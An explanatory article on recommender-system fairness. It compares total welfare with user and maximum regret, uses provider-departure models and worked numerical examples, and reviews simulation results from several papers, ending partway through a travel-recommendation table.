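# Total welfare and maximum user regret in recommender systems: when is a welfare-maximising allocation fair?

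## What do total welfare, user regret and maximum regret measure?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each person from a large stock of films, songs, news articles, products or job advertisements. The people who receive the recommendations are the system's *users*, and those who supply the items, such as film studios, musicians, publishers and shops, are its *providers*.

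Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, breaks recommendation into three steps. The system predicts how relevant each item is to the user, ranks the items by that prediction and displays the top of the ranking, typically between one and twenty items because screen space is limited. The predictions are based on past behaviour, which includes explicit feedback, such as star ratings and "likes", and indirect evidence of what the user enjoyed, such as clicks and purchases. A common method, collaborative filtering, recommends to each user what people with similar histories liked.

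On real platforms, unlike in this description, one user's list can affect another's. For example, providers need an audience to stay, so a choice that suits one user can leave another worse off. The operator then has to decide whose recommendations get worse and by how much, and needs numbers to reason about that decision.

### Utility and total welfare

A *policy* is the rule by which a recommender decides which content each user sees. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) represents a policy as a table of the probabilities that the system recommends each item to each user. Suppose a user would get 10 units of benefit from a drama and 5 from a documentary. A policy that recommends the drama 70% of the time and the documentary 30% of the time gives that user 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 units on average.

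These units measure *user utility*, which is how much a user gets out of the recommendations received. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) starts with a reward for each match between a user's request and a provider, then combines the user's sequence of rewards into one number. The simplest method is to add the rewards up. Another is to discount later rewards, on the assumption that a third good film in an evening adds less than the first. With a discount factor of 0.5, three matches worth 4 each yield 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 units instead of 12. The paper also averages utility over the long run, so a policy that serves people well for a week and badly ever after scores poorly.

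Utility can also include costs. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulate travellers who receive suggestions for outings, and they define utility as the enjoyment of the outing minus the time and money spent on the trip. A highly rated restaurant across town can therefore have negative utility. Real platforms seldom have such a direct measure of utility. Most rely on proxies such as whether the user comes back, as Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) point out in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*.

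Given a utility for every user, *total welfare* is the sum. If U(u, π) is the utility of user u under policy π, then

W(π) = sum of U(u, π) over all users u.

The *utilitarian rule* is to choose the policy with the highest W. If the number of users is fixed, maximising the total is equivalent to maximising the average.

### User regret and maximum regret

A total gives no information about who gets what. *User regret* supplies some, by comparing each user's utility with the best the system could have done for that user alone. Write B(u) for the utility that u would get from the policy best for u. Then

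Regret(u, π) = B(u) − U(u, π).

*Maximum regret* is the largest of these losses:

MR(π) = the largest Regret(u, π) of any user u.

A user with zero regret gets everything the system could have provided. Regret is never negative, because no policy gives a user more than that user's best one. Regret here measures a shortfall, not a feeling, so a user may have high regret and never find out that anything better was possible.

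B(u) is a demanding standard because the policy that achieves it is designed for u alone. That policy keeps all of u's favourite providers on the platform regardless of the effect on other users, and it will usually serve those users poorly. Mladenov and colleagues therefore expect every policy to have a very high maximum regret, and they treat the figure as a reference point. Under a mild assumption, B(u) is also a constant, equal to the utility u would get if every request went to the best-matching provider and all of those providers were still present. So whatever policy the platform adopts, each unit of utility that u gains lowers u's regret by one unit.

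The sum of all users' regrets equals the sum of the B(u) minus total welfare. Since the sum of the B(u) is the same under every policy, maximising total welfare is equivalent to minimising *total* regret. The *minimax-regret rule* instead chooses the policy that minimises the largest regret of any user.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) studies how one predictive model can serve several groups of people. It places the minimax-regret rule in a family of rules that Yu described in 1973. Each rule raises every regret to some power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, and the best policy is the one with the lowest score. With p = 1, the score is total regret. As p grows, the largest regrets weigh more, and in the limit only the largest counts, which gives the minimax-regret rule. A designer who finds both ends too extreme can choose a value of p in between.

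Regret also depends on the choice of baseline, as Boutilier and colleagues note, so a regret figure is hard to interpret without its baseline. The baseline could be, for example, the user's own best outcome or a default policy, such as the one a platform already runs. Even Mladenov and colleagues, in a small worked example, measure losses against the *myopic policy*, which always shows each user the best current match and ignores later effects.

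### Regret in the study of learning algorithms

In computer science, "regret" usually refers to a different quantity, the loss that an algorithm accumulates while it is still finding out what works. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it in the standard way, as the cumulative loss relative to a strategy that always selects the best option. Researchers look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

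*Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to recommenders. A service releases new films that it has no viewing data on. It shows a random film to some fraction of each day's users and shows everyone else the film that currently looks best for them. The random choices lower today's reward but improve tomorrow's estimates. The paper measures regret by subtracting each user's expected reward under that day's policy from their expected reward from the best film, then adding these differences over all users and days. Suppose there are 1,000 users and two films, the service shows 10% of users a random film, and the wrong film gives a user 3 units less reward than the right one. About 50 of the 100 users shown a random film get the wrong one, and if the service chooses correctly for the other 900, the day's regret is 150.

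For a single user, the learning theorist's subtraction looks just like user regret, so the two are easily confused. But the learning theorist adds up the losses, so a cumulative regret of 150 could mean that fifty people lost 3 units each or that one person lost 150. These losses arise because the algorithm lacks information, and more data reduces them. Mladenov and colleagues instead assume a system with complete information about users and providers, so the losses in their model come from conflict between users, and more data would not remove them. Uğurel and Yabe contrast their own measure, which is what the user lost by following a recommendation, with the usual one, which is what the platform lost by recommending badly.

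### Three users and four policies

Suppose a platform has three users, A, B and C, and can run exactly one of four policies.

| Policy | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Total welfare | Lowest utility | Regrets of A, B, C | Maximum regret | Lowest normalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 4 | 4, 3, 0 | 4 | 0.60 |
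| R | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9, 7, 3 | 9 | 0.10 |

A can get at most 10 from any of the four, B at most 8 and C at most 4. Each user's regret is this maximum minus their utility.

A utilitarian chooses P, with a total of 18. A and B get everything they could have had, and C gets nothing.

The *maximin rule* is to choose the policy that gives its worst-off user the most utility. Here that is Q, where the lowest utility is 4. Han and colleagues call this rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to the worst-off. Boutilier and colleagues observe that the rule can greatly reduce everyone else's utility. In this example, A and B together lose 7 units so that C can gain 4.

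Under the minimax-regret rule, the platform chooses R, where nobody falls more than 2 units short. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951 for decisions under uncertainty, where the worst case ranges over possible states of the world; here it ranges over people. P and Q have the same maximum regret, 4, but under P the person who falls 4 units short is C, who ends with nothing, while under Q it is A, who still has 6 and remains the best-off of the three. Maximum regret measures the size of the largest shortfall, not how well off the person who suffers it is.

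This simplified example has to assume that the platform cannot randomise between P and Q, although probabilistic policies allow this. If the platform chose P or Q with equal probability, the average utilities would be 8, 6.5 and 2, which is as good as R for A and C and better for B.

C can never get more than 4 units, whereas A can get 10, so a loss of 4 is arguably worse for C than for A. *Normalised utility* accounts for this by dividing each user's utility by the best that user could get. Under Q the three users reach 60%, 62.5% and 100% of their best; under R they reach 80%, 75% and 50%; under P, C gets 0%. Q has both the highest minimum and the highest sum of normalised utilities. Greenwood and colleagues use the lowest normalised utility to measure fairness to users. They normalise so that the scale of a user's utilities doesn't affect the recommendations and a user whom no item satisfies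 doesn't distort them. Han and colleagues use a similar measure, each party's improvement over some fallback as a share of the most that party could improve. If S is the fallback, C's share under P is minus one third, because C would have been better off under S.

Multiplying all of C's utilities by ten, as if C had answered on a different scale, changes what total welfare, maximin and minimax regret each recommend, although the normalised utilities stay the same. C now gets 0, 40, 20 and 10 from the four policies. Q has the highest total, 51, and the lowest maximum regret, 4. R now has the highest minimum, where the worst-off user is B with 6. All three rules assume that a unit of utility means the same for A as for C. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison, and Boutilier and colleagues list it among the difficulties of choosing any objective for a recommender. Normalising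 does not remove the problem, because it assumes that a tenth of one user's best utility matters as much as a tenth of another's.

Machine-learning researchers more often approach fairness through groups. *Group fairness* requires some average outcome to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups such as men and women. In recommendation, as Rampisela describes it, this could mean that users of different ages get equally good recommendations. If A and B form one group and C the other, the group averages are 9 and 0 under P, 5.5 and 4 under Q, 7 and 2 under R, and 1 and 1 under S. Only S has equal averages, but all three users do worse under S than under Q or R. Economists call S *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that another allocation makes someone better off and no one worse off. Moving from Q to S for the sake of equality would be *levelling down*, which means reaching equality by making the better-off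 worse off while helping no one.

That verdict depends heavily on how strictly one reads the requirement and where one draws the groups. A designer who tolerated a gap of 1.5 could keep Q. If B were one group and A and C the other, Q would meet the requirement exactly, with an average of 5 in each group, even though A and C differ by 2. If the requirement were to equalise regret instead of utility, only R would meet it under the original grouping, since everyone loses 2 there.

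The fictitious numbers in the table illustrate how total welfare trades off against maximum regret, and raise the separate question of whether the policy with the highest total is fair. Moving from P to R lowers total welfare by 2 units and halves the maximum regret, but we would need a model or data to tell whether a real platform could achieve this for so small a loss of welfare. On fairness, Mladenov and colleagues argue that the outcomes of their welfare-maximising policies are "fairer in a utilitarian sense" than those of myopic ones, though they concede that the utilitarian approach may not always be appropriate. P makes their claim harder to accept, because it has the highest total of the four policies and leaves C with nothing.

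## Why can a recommender not give every user the best match?

Any number of people can stream the same film on the same evening, and one more copy costs almost nothing. If limited supply were the only obstacle, a recommender could treat each user separately and show everyone their best match. This would maximise total welfare and bring maximum regret to zero, so the platform would face no trade-off between them.

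That reasoning holds as long as the recommender's choices don't change what content is available. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* that, in their model, if no creator ever leaves, maximising total engagement splits into a separate problem for each user, because no user needs others to help keep a favourite creator on the platform. But many creators need an audience to keep making films, songs and articles, and the recommender has a limited audience to divide among them, even though it can show the same item to any number of users.

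### Providers need an audience

Mladenov and colleagues build their model on this dependence. Each provider has a *viability threshold*, the amount of user engagement (such as views or time spent) it needs to stay on the platform. Suppose a channel about medieval music needs 1,000 viewers a month, and 900 users like it better than anything else. If the recommender shows every user the best match, the channel gets only 900 viewers and closes, and all 900 have to watch something they like less. To keep the channel open, the platform must send it another 100 people who would have preferred other channels. Mladenov and colleagues call this a subsidy, in which those 100 people get worse recommendations so that the 900 can keep their favourite channel.

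There is decent evidence that attention affects how much people produce. Srinivasan (2023) studied posts that went viral on Reddit and TikTok and found that their producers more than doubled their output for a month. The response was concave, meaning that the first units of attention mattered most. In another Reddit experiment, *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, researchers randomly gave anonymous awards to 905 users' posts, and the recipients then posted more often and at greater length, especially if they were new to the site. But these experiments added attention, while the model concerns what happens when there is too little of it, and a concave response does not by itself imply a sharp cut-off. A finding by Qian and Xie, cited by Huttenlocher and colleagues, is more relevant. When a star left the streaming platform Twitch, viewing fell in the star's categories, and smaller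 creators of similar content reduced their efforts.

Many users are also providers, which links them in a second way. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report an eight-day experiment on a large video platform in January 2021. For a tenth of users, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators. Those users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos. They had not become more popular, so extra attention cannot explain the increase. The researchers suggest that seeing so many popular creators discourages people from making videos. If so, giving one user a slightly worse match can lead to more content for the others.

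### The model

In the model, users send *queries*, which are requests for content that vary around each user's interests. The recommender matches each query to one provider, and the rewards from these matches make up the user's utility.

Time is divided into *epochs* of fixed length, such as months. Users never leave, but at the end of each epoch, any provider that received less engagement than its threshold leaves for good and takes its content with it.

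Since there are finitely many providers and none return after leaving, departures eventually stop. The remaining providers form an *equilibrium* of the policy, meaning they all stay for as long as the policy runs. Different policies lead to different equilibria, and Mladenov and colleagues compare them by long-run average welfare, the average total welfare per epoch over an unlimited number of epochs.

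In this model, a fixed policy can achieve as much average welfare as any policy that changes its matches over time, for example when a provider comes close to leaving. Under any policy, departures eventually stop. From then on, every provider the policy uses reaches its threshold in every epoch. The platform could therefore have adopted any of these later matchings at the start and repeated it for ever, so none of them can have higher welfare than the best repeatable matching. The earlier epochs may have had higher welfare, but they are finite in number and do not affect the long-run average. The platform therefore only has to find, for a single epoch, the matching with the highest total welfare among those that give every provider they use at least its threshold.

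This argument requires each epoch to bring exactly the expected number of queries of each kind. With millions of users and long epochs, this is a reasonable approximation by the law of large numbers.

### A small subsidy that saves a provider

The first of two worked examples in the paper has six users and three providers on a line, with neighbouring providers 2 apart. A match is worth 2 minus the distance between user and provider, with a minimum of 0. Each user sends one query per period, and each provider needs two users per period to stay.

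Users 1 and 2 are located at provider 1, user 4 at provider 2 and user 6 at provider 3. User 3 is almost halfway between providers 1 and 2, and gets 1 + ε from provider 1 and 1 − ε from provider 2, where ε is a small positive number. User 5 is almost halfway between providers 2 and 3 and slightly prefers provider 2.

| | Myopic policy, first period | Myopic policy, later periods | Users 3 and 5 both move | Only user 3 moves |
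|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| User 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| User 3 | 1 + ε | 1 + ε | 1 − ε | 0 |
| User 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| User 5 | 1 + ε | 1 + ε | 1 − ε | 1 + ε |
| User 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 + 2ε | 8 + 2ε | 10 − 2ε | 9 + ε |
| Largest regret | 0 | 2 | 2ε | 1 + ε |

The myopic policy gives provider 1 three users, provider 2 two and provider 3 only one. Provider 3 leaves, so user 6 has to go to provider 2 and gets nothing from the match. Total welfare therefore falls from 10 + 2ε to 8 + 2ε and stays there.

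The platform can prevent this, but the three providers need all six users to meet their threshold of two each. If user 5 moves to provider 3, provider 2 has only one user left, so user 3 must also move from provider 1 to provider 2. Each of these two users loses 2ε, and total welfare is 10 − 2ε in every period. With ε = 0.1, this allocation yields less than the myopic policy in the first period (9.8 against 10.2), but its cumulative welfare is higher after two periods (19.6 against 18.4).

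In this example, the policy that maximises total welfare is also the fairer one. Compared with the long run under the myopic policy, the subsidy raises the total by 2 − 4ε and reduces the largest regret from 2 to 2ε. Mladenov and colleagues note that it also narrows the gap between users' utilities, although the objective does not include equality.

The last column shows another way to keep all three providers. Only user 3 moves, to provider 3, and gets nothing. For small ε, this gives lower total welfare and a much higher maximum regret than sharing the burden. Sharing lowers total welfare by 4ε, while placing the whole burden on user 3 lowers it by 1 + ε. But once ε exceeds one third, leaving user 3 with nothing is better under the utilitarian rule.

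### A small gain that costs one user a lot

In the second example, maximising total welfare conflicts with minimising the maximum user regret. There are twelve users and two providers. To stay on the platform, provider 1 needs two users per period and provider 2 needs ten. The myopic policy sends users 1 to 3 to provider 1 and the other nine to provider 2. Provider 2 is one user short, so it leaves, and its nine users get nothing from then on. Provider 2 was worth only ε to each of them, so the largest regret on the platform is ε. The three users of provider 1 continue to get a total of 5 + 4ε.

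If the platform sends user 3 to provider 2 instead, both providers stay. Nine users regain ε each, and user 3 loses 8ε:

(5 + 4ε) + 9ε − 8ε = 5 + 5ε.

The move raises total welfare by ε and maximum regret from ε to 8ε. With ε = 0.1, total welfare rises by 0.1, while maximum regret rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The platform would therefore make the move under the utilitarian rule but not under the minimax-regret rule.

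User 3 gives up 0.8 so that nine other users can have 0.1 each. No match is worth more than 2, so if three users share 5.4 units, each must have at least 1.4. After the move user 3 still has at least 0.6, six times as much as any of the nine. The move raises the worst-off users from 0 to 0.1, so it is better under the maximin rule as well as the utilitarian one. A designer who adopted minimax regret to protect the badly off would take away the 0.1 that each of the nine gets, to spare a better-off user.

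### When users leave as well

Mladenov and colleagues' model assumes that users never leave, however bad their recommendations are. Huttenlocher and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the platform recommends a fixed number of creators to each user in each period. A user leaves permanently if any recommendation falls below a minimum level of engagement, or if there are too few recommendations. A creator leaves if too few users see their work, however much those users enjoy it.

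In the simplest example, two creators each need an audience of three users to stay on the platform. Two users like only the first creator, three like only the second, and a sixth would accept either but prefers the second. If the recommender gives everyone their favourite, the first creator gets only two users and leaves, and then those two users leave as well. Total engagement falls from about 5.87 to 3.87 per period. If the recommender instead sends the sixth user to the first creator, that user's engagement is 0.5 rather than 0.87, but everyone stays and the total remains at 5.5.

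Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that a platform that looks only at users' current preferences can lose all its users and creators, even when another policy would have kept them all. A small case of their construction has three creators, one mainstream and two at opposite extremes, and six users, two at each extreme and two near the middle. To stay, each user needs two recommendations per period and each creator needs four users. If the platform shows users their favourites, all six see the mainstream creator, but each extreme creator gets only three users and leaves. The remaining creator cannot fill two recommendations, so every user leaves too, and after two periods the platform is empty. Everyone would have stayed if the platform had shown the two users near the middle both extreme creators instead of the mainstream one. Each creator would then have had exactly four users, though those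 two users' engagement would have been about a quarter lower.

Engagement can also collapse when users and creators are placed at random, as Huttenlocher and colleagues show using thresholds that together use up every available recommendation. With six creators, four recommendations per user and very many users, the favourites-only policy achieves on average at most about 5% of the best possible long-run engagement, provided that the best policy can nearly always keep some users. But these users are less forgiving than real people, who skip a bad recommendation and scroll on. Huttenlocher and colleagues list more flexible users among the extensions they hope to study. The 5% figure is evidence that departures can cause further departures, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

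Even when the recommender looks ahead, the best policy in this model settles on the self-sustaining set of users and creators with the highest total engagement, which may exclude some people. Finding that set is also hard. If only creators can leave, a fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the highest total. If users can leave too, guaranteeing any constant fraction is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

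### Unknown preferences and uncertain audiences

Both models assume that the platform knows all preferences and thresholds, that tastes and content never change, and that providers decide only whether to stay. Mladenov and colleagues call some of their assumptions restrictive and unrealistic, and later work has relaxed each of these.

Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023), in *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, study a platform where users arrive at random and the platform has to learn what they like while providers are already deciding whether to leave. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user and two providers, each worth 1 to its own kind and 0 to the other. There are 100 visits per month, and a provider leaves if it gets fewer than 40. Giving every user the best match sends each provider 50 visits a month on average, but in about 3.5% of months one provider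 gets fewer than 40. This is almost certain to happen within 200 months, and from then on half the users get nothing. So the platform sometimes has to subsidise a provider with extra visits, even if that provider is popular enough on average.

If the second provider needs 60 visits a month and the first only 10, the subsidy must be permanent. The platform diverts about 10 visits a month and achieves an average utility of 0.9 per visit, against 0.5 if it lets the second provider go. But if only a tenth of visits come from users of the second kind, keeping their provider means diverting 50 visits a month, and the average is 0.5 with the provider and 0.9 without it. A utilitarian platform therefore lets the provider go, and the minority get nothing, like user C under policy P in the three-user example. With the subsidy, the minority would get 1 per visit and the majority about 0.44, so a platform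 following maximin or minimax regret would keep the provider. The risk of losing a provider thus gives a utilitarian platform a reason to protect niche users only when there are enough of them, or when protecting them requires diverting few visits.

Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that two simple policies, never subsidising and always keeping every provider, can each lead to regret that grows in proportion to the number of visits. Regret here means cumulative loss, as in learning theory. A more selective algorithm avoids losses that grow this fast, but it needs the providers' thresholds as input. If providers keep them private, no algorithm can avoid such losses in every case.

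Subsidising a creator with diverted viewers also takes more from those viewers when it is uncertain whether the creator will leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a numerical example in which two groups of 100 users favour a mainstream creator and a group of 10 favours a niche one. The niche creator gets 10 of 210 views, well below a threshold of 10%, and almost certainly leaves, which reduces the small group's best available match from 0.9 to 0.2. If the threshold were sharp, 11 more viewers would be enough to keep the creator. The viewers who lose least from being diverted lose 0.5 each, so the subsidy would take 5.5 units from them and gain the small group 7. In the example, however, a creator exactly at the threshold still leaves with a probability of one half. Diverting 14 viewers takes the full 7 units from them and raises the chance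 of the creator staying to only about 81%. On these figures, a platform that maximised total welfare would let the niche creator go.

Providers may also leave gradually. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models groups of providers that grow or shrink over time with the exposure they receive, and groups of viewers that do the same with their satisfaction. Larger groups of providers supply better content. If every group of providers improves with size at the same constant rate, the myopic policy is best in the long run. It can fail when the rates differ, because a group that starts out mediocre may overtake the others once it has grown. A forward-looking policy beat the myopic one on artificial data, but the two did about equally well in a simulation fitted to viewing data from 1,411 users of a video app. The conflict between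 users therefore exists in theory but may be small on some platforms.

### Changing tastes and strategic providers

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) relaxes the assumption of fixed tastes. In its model, users' opinions shift in response to the creators they see, and creators shift in response to their audiences. This makes user regret harder to define, because the best the system could do for a user can change. If the platform has moved a user towards mainstream content, that user's regret may be low when measured by their new tastes but high when measured by their old ones.

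Real providers can also decide how hard to work. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) model creators who work harder when they expect more attention. Their model has no fixed viability threshold, but users still affect one another because each additional viewer gives a creator a reason to make better content for all the others. The platform maximises advertising revenue, and its best policy shows some viewers content that is not worth their time, even when it knows everyone's preferences. It gives the least able creators no attention at all. Niche categories have few viewers to motivate creators, so only very able creators survive in them. When the platform has to infer viewers' preferences and creators' abilities, whole categories can disappear.

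Two related models also make early support depend on a creator's prospects. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), newcomers choose the quality of their work before they join, based on the exposure and pay they expect at the start. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) finds that a revenue-maximising platform supports a weaker creator only above a minimum level of capability, and even then keeps that creator's following below its natural size. Users who lose their favourite creators under such a policy do so because the platform maximises revenue, which may not maximise total welfare.

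*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports an earlier proof that if creators compete for users and the platform shows each user the K best matches, the loss of user welfare is at most of the order of 1/log K. This bound shrinks slowly as K grows (going from 10 recommendations to 100 halves it). Huttenlocher and colleagues, however, find that a similar policy can empty the platform, and they suggest that the difference may lie in what creators care about. The proof assumes that creators benefit when users enjoy the recommendations, so creators and users want much the same thing. In Huttenlocher and colleagues' model, creators care only about the size of their audience, so a creator with a small but devoted audience leaves.

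## How much regret does maximising welfare cause in simulations?

Mladenov and colleagues tested their model in 2020 by simulating small platforms with 566 to about 10,000 users. In each epoch, every user sends one query and the recommender returns one or more providers. All providers have the same viability threshold.

The simulations compare the myopic policy with one designed to maximise total welfare. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so the researchers approximate it. They first solve an easier version of the problem that allows keeping a fraction of a provider, then round each fraction to a decision to keep or drop the provider. The optimisation has an optional penalty for high maximum regret, but the experiments do not vary it.

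### Welfare and surviving providers

The first experiment uses 50 providers and artificial users in a space where distance represents difference in taste. A user's utility is minus the distance to the recommended provider, so zero is a perfect match. In the uniform population, all topics are about equally popular. In the skewed population, central topics have many users, while outlying topics have few users with narrower interests. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

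| Population | Policy | Average utility | Surviving providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Myopic | −2.41 ± 0.59 | 43.8 ± 1.9 |
| Uniform | Welfare-seeking | −1.23 ± 0.57 | 48.0 ± 2.1 |
| Skewed | Myopic | −5.68 ± 0.61 | 34.4 ± 2.0 |
| Skewed | Welfare-seeking | −3.40 ± 1.10 | 42.0 ± 3.4 |

The welfare-seeking policy roughly halves the average distance in the uniform population. In the skewed population it reduces the distance by 40%, but the absolute reduction is almost twice as large (2.28 against 1.18) because the myopic policy loses more niche providers there. Both policies had little slack, since each provider needed 80 users and keeping all 50 would have taken 4,000 of the roughly 4,500 users.

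Two other simulations take users' tastes from real data. One uses about 100,000 film ratings by 600 people from MovieLens, a public dataset. Mladenov and colleagues ignored the scores and used only which films each person had rated, so utility in this simulation reflects how likely people are to watch a film, not how much they enjoy it. The other uses a 2010 record of who followed whom on Twitter, with popular accounts as the providers. On both datasets, the welfare-seeking policy kept more providers and achieved higher average utility than the myopic one.

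Only the users' tastes in these simulations are real, since providers leave according to the model's rule. The thresholds are so high that most providers must leave under any policy, though the policy affects which ones survive. In the film simulation, 1,000 users each get one recommendation per epoch and each of the 250 films needs 10, so at most 100 films can survive if every recommendation counts once. In the Twitter simulation, at most 56 of 300 accounts can survive.

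Recommending a wider variety of providers is not enough to achieve these gains. Mladenov and colleagues tried a policy that chose providers at random, favouring better matches, and it did worse than the myopic policy. A subsidy gives some users a worse match whichever provider receives it, and it only helps if it brings that provider up to its threshold.

*RecSim NG* (2021), by some of the same researchers, includes a simpler follow-up simulation in which providers do not leave but produce fewer items when they get less engagement. It has 2,000 users and 80 providers, and the recommender subsidises providers with below-average engagement by raising their scores, up to a cap. With a moderate cap, cumulative utility per user was 161.34, against 130.77 under the myopic policy, a gain of 23%. With higher caps, utility fell because users got content too far from their interests. Subsidies can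 therefore raise average utility even when providers do not leave, but the experiment did not measure regret.

### Regret when later recommendations count for less

Mladenov and colleagues measured regret in a separate experiment on the skewed artificial population, with 50 providers and about 900 users. Each user received four recommendations per epoch. The researchers varied the discount factor from 0.1, where each recommendation counts a tenth as much as the one before, to 1.0, where all four count equally.

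The table shows five of the twelve factors they tried. In each pair, the welfare-seeking policy comes first and the myopic policy second.

| Discount factor | Average utility | Maximum regret | Maximum regret ÷ average utility | Surviving providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.02 / 13.49 | 7.24 ± 0.77 / 10.17 ± 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.75 | 47.2 / 11.8 |
| 0.51 | 30.44 / 23.08 | 14.19 ± 1.46 / 17.40 ± 0.35 | 0.47 / 0.75 | 44.8 / 11.8 |
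| 0.75 | 43.69 / 33.44 | 24.61 ± 1.31 / 25.21 ± 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.75 | 41.8 / 11.8 |
| 0.84 | 49.51 / 37.91 | 28.95 ± 1.11 / 28.57 ± 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.75 | 39.8 / 11.8 |
| 1.0 | 63.62 / 48.59 | 37.89 ± 1.39 / 36.62 ± 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 34.2 / 11.8 |

The welfare-seeking policy has higher average utility than the myopic policy at every factor. At 0.1 it also has much lower maximum regret, so the platform does better on both measures by using it. This advantage in regret shrinks as later recommendations gain weight, and it reverses between 0.75 and 0.84. From 0.84 upward, the welfare-seeking policy has slightly higher maximum regret.

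The gaps around the switch are smaller than the spread between runs. Even at 1.0, the gap is 1.27 and the welfare-seeking policy's spread is 1.39. The experiment is therefore good evidence that maximising welfare lowers maximum regret when returns diminish steeply, but weak evidence that it ever raises it in this population.

The raw figures also exaggerate how much regret grows, because a higher discount factor increases every utility. The four recommendations have a combined weight of 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 1.111 at a factor of 0.1, and of 4 at a factor of 1.0. Dividing by these weights puts the results on one scale. The myopic policy then has an average utility of about 12.1 and a maximum regret of about 9.2 at every factor, because it ignores discounting and always makes the same recommendations. As the factor rises from 0.1 to 1.0 and returns diminish less steeply, the welfare-seeking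 policy's average utility falls only slightly, from 16.2 to 15.9, but its maximum regret rises by almost half, from 6.5 to 9.5.

Dividing maximum regret by average utility also removes the effect of scale. The ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.60 for the welfare-seeking policy and stays at about 0.75 for the myopic one. At a factor of 1.0, the welfare-seeking policy has the lower ratio only because its average utility is higher, which does not help the user with the largest regret. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 10 units to everyone's utility under every policy would lower the ratio without changing anyone's regret.

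Mladenov and colleagues describe maximum regret in their model as "quite low", especially with diminishing returns. That description is generous, since the loss equals 40% to 60% of the average user's utility. But regret is measured against the policy that is best for the user with the most regret alone, which is a demanding baseline.

### Why diminishing returns help

In the model, a view in the fourth position counts as much towards a provider's threshold as a view in the first, although the positions can differ greatly in value to the user. The platform can therefore give each user an excellent first recommendation and use the later ones to help providers reach their thresholds.

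Suppose a user's best match is worth 10 units, a subsidised match is worth 4, and the platform puts one subsidised match in fourth position. With a discount factor of 1.0, the user loses 6 of a possible 40 units, or 15%. With a factor of 0.1, the user loses 0.006 of 11.11 units, or about 0.05%, and the provider still gets its view. Because subsidies take so little from users at 0.1, the policy keeps 47 of the 50 providers, compared with only 34 at 1.0, and few users lose a favourite.

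This result assumes that users watch the fourth recommendation as fully as the first, even though they get almost nothing from it. If they skip it or watch for only a few seconds, the provider gets less engagement. Diminishing returns would still reduce how much utility a user loses from each subsidised recommendation, but the platform would need more of these recommendations to save a provider.

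Discounting is also only one kind of diminishing return. Mladenov and colleagues tried a second method designed for S-shaped utility, where extra reward adds little at first, then more, then little again. It kept more providers than the myopic policy early on, but in some settings it slowly lost them. They suspect that rounding errors or stopping the computation too soon caused the decline, so these trials provide little evidence about regret under S-shaped utility.

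### Who loses

In the large simulation with artificial users, the welfare-seeking policy improved the distribution of utility overall but left some of the best-off users worse off than under the myopic policy. These users already had popular tastes or good matches, and the policy used some of their recommendations to support other providers. A utilitarian and an egalitarian could both welcome this transfer if the gains went to people who had less.

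The regret figures do not show whether they did. The user with the largest regret could be one of these well-off users, or a niche user whose favourite provider left despite the subsidies. At a discount factor of 1.0, about 16 of the 50 providers leave under the welfare-seeking policy, so many niche users could have lost their favourite provider.

### Travellers who follow bad advice

Recommendations can also harm users when no provider leaves. In the 2026 travel simulation by Uğurel and Yabe, 250 travellers choose an outing after work each day in a city of 18 by 18 blocks. They all drive, so they slow one another down on busy roads. The recommenders learn from feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measure the results on day 60 and average them over five runs.

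The regret of a recommendation is the utility of the best outing available to the traveller minus the utility of the recommended one. A regret filter withholds any outing whose estimated regret exceeds a ceiling. A second filter withholds outings that are too unlikely to be worth the trip. When a recommender abstains, travellers choose for themselves. An "oracle" that knows everyone's true preferences serves as a reference point.

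The last column of the table gives the share of travellers whose outing was worse with the recommender than in a matched run without it.

| Recommender | Mean utility per trip | Trips with negative utility | Abstention rate | Gini coefficient | Travellers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | 0.159 | n/a |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 0.151 | 39.7% |
| At least a 30% chance of being worth it | 0.214 | 25.6% | 56.3% | 0.155 | 31.4% |
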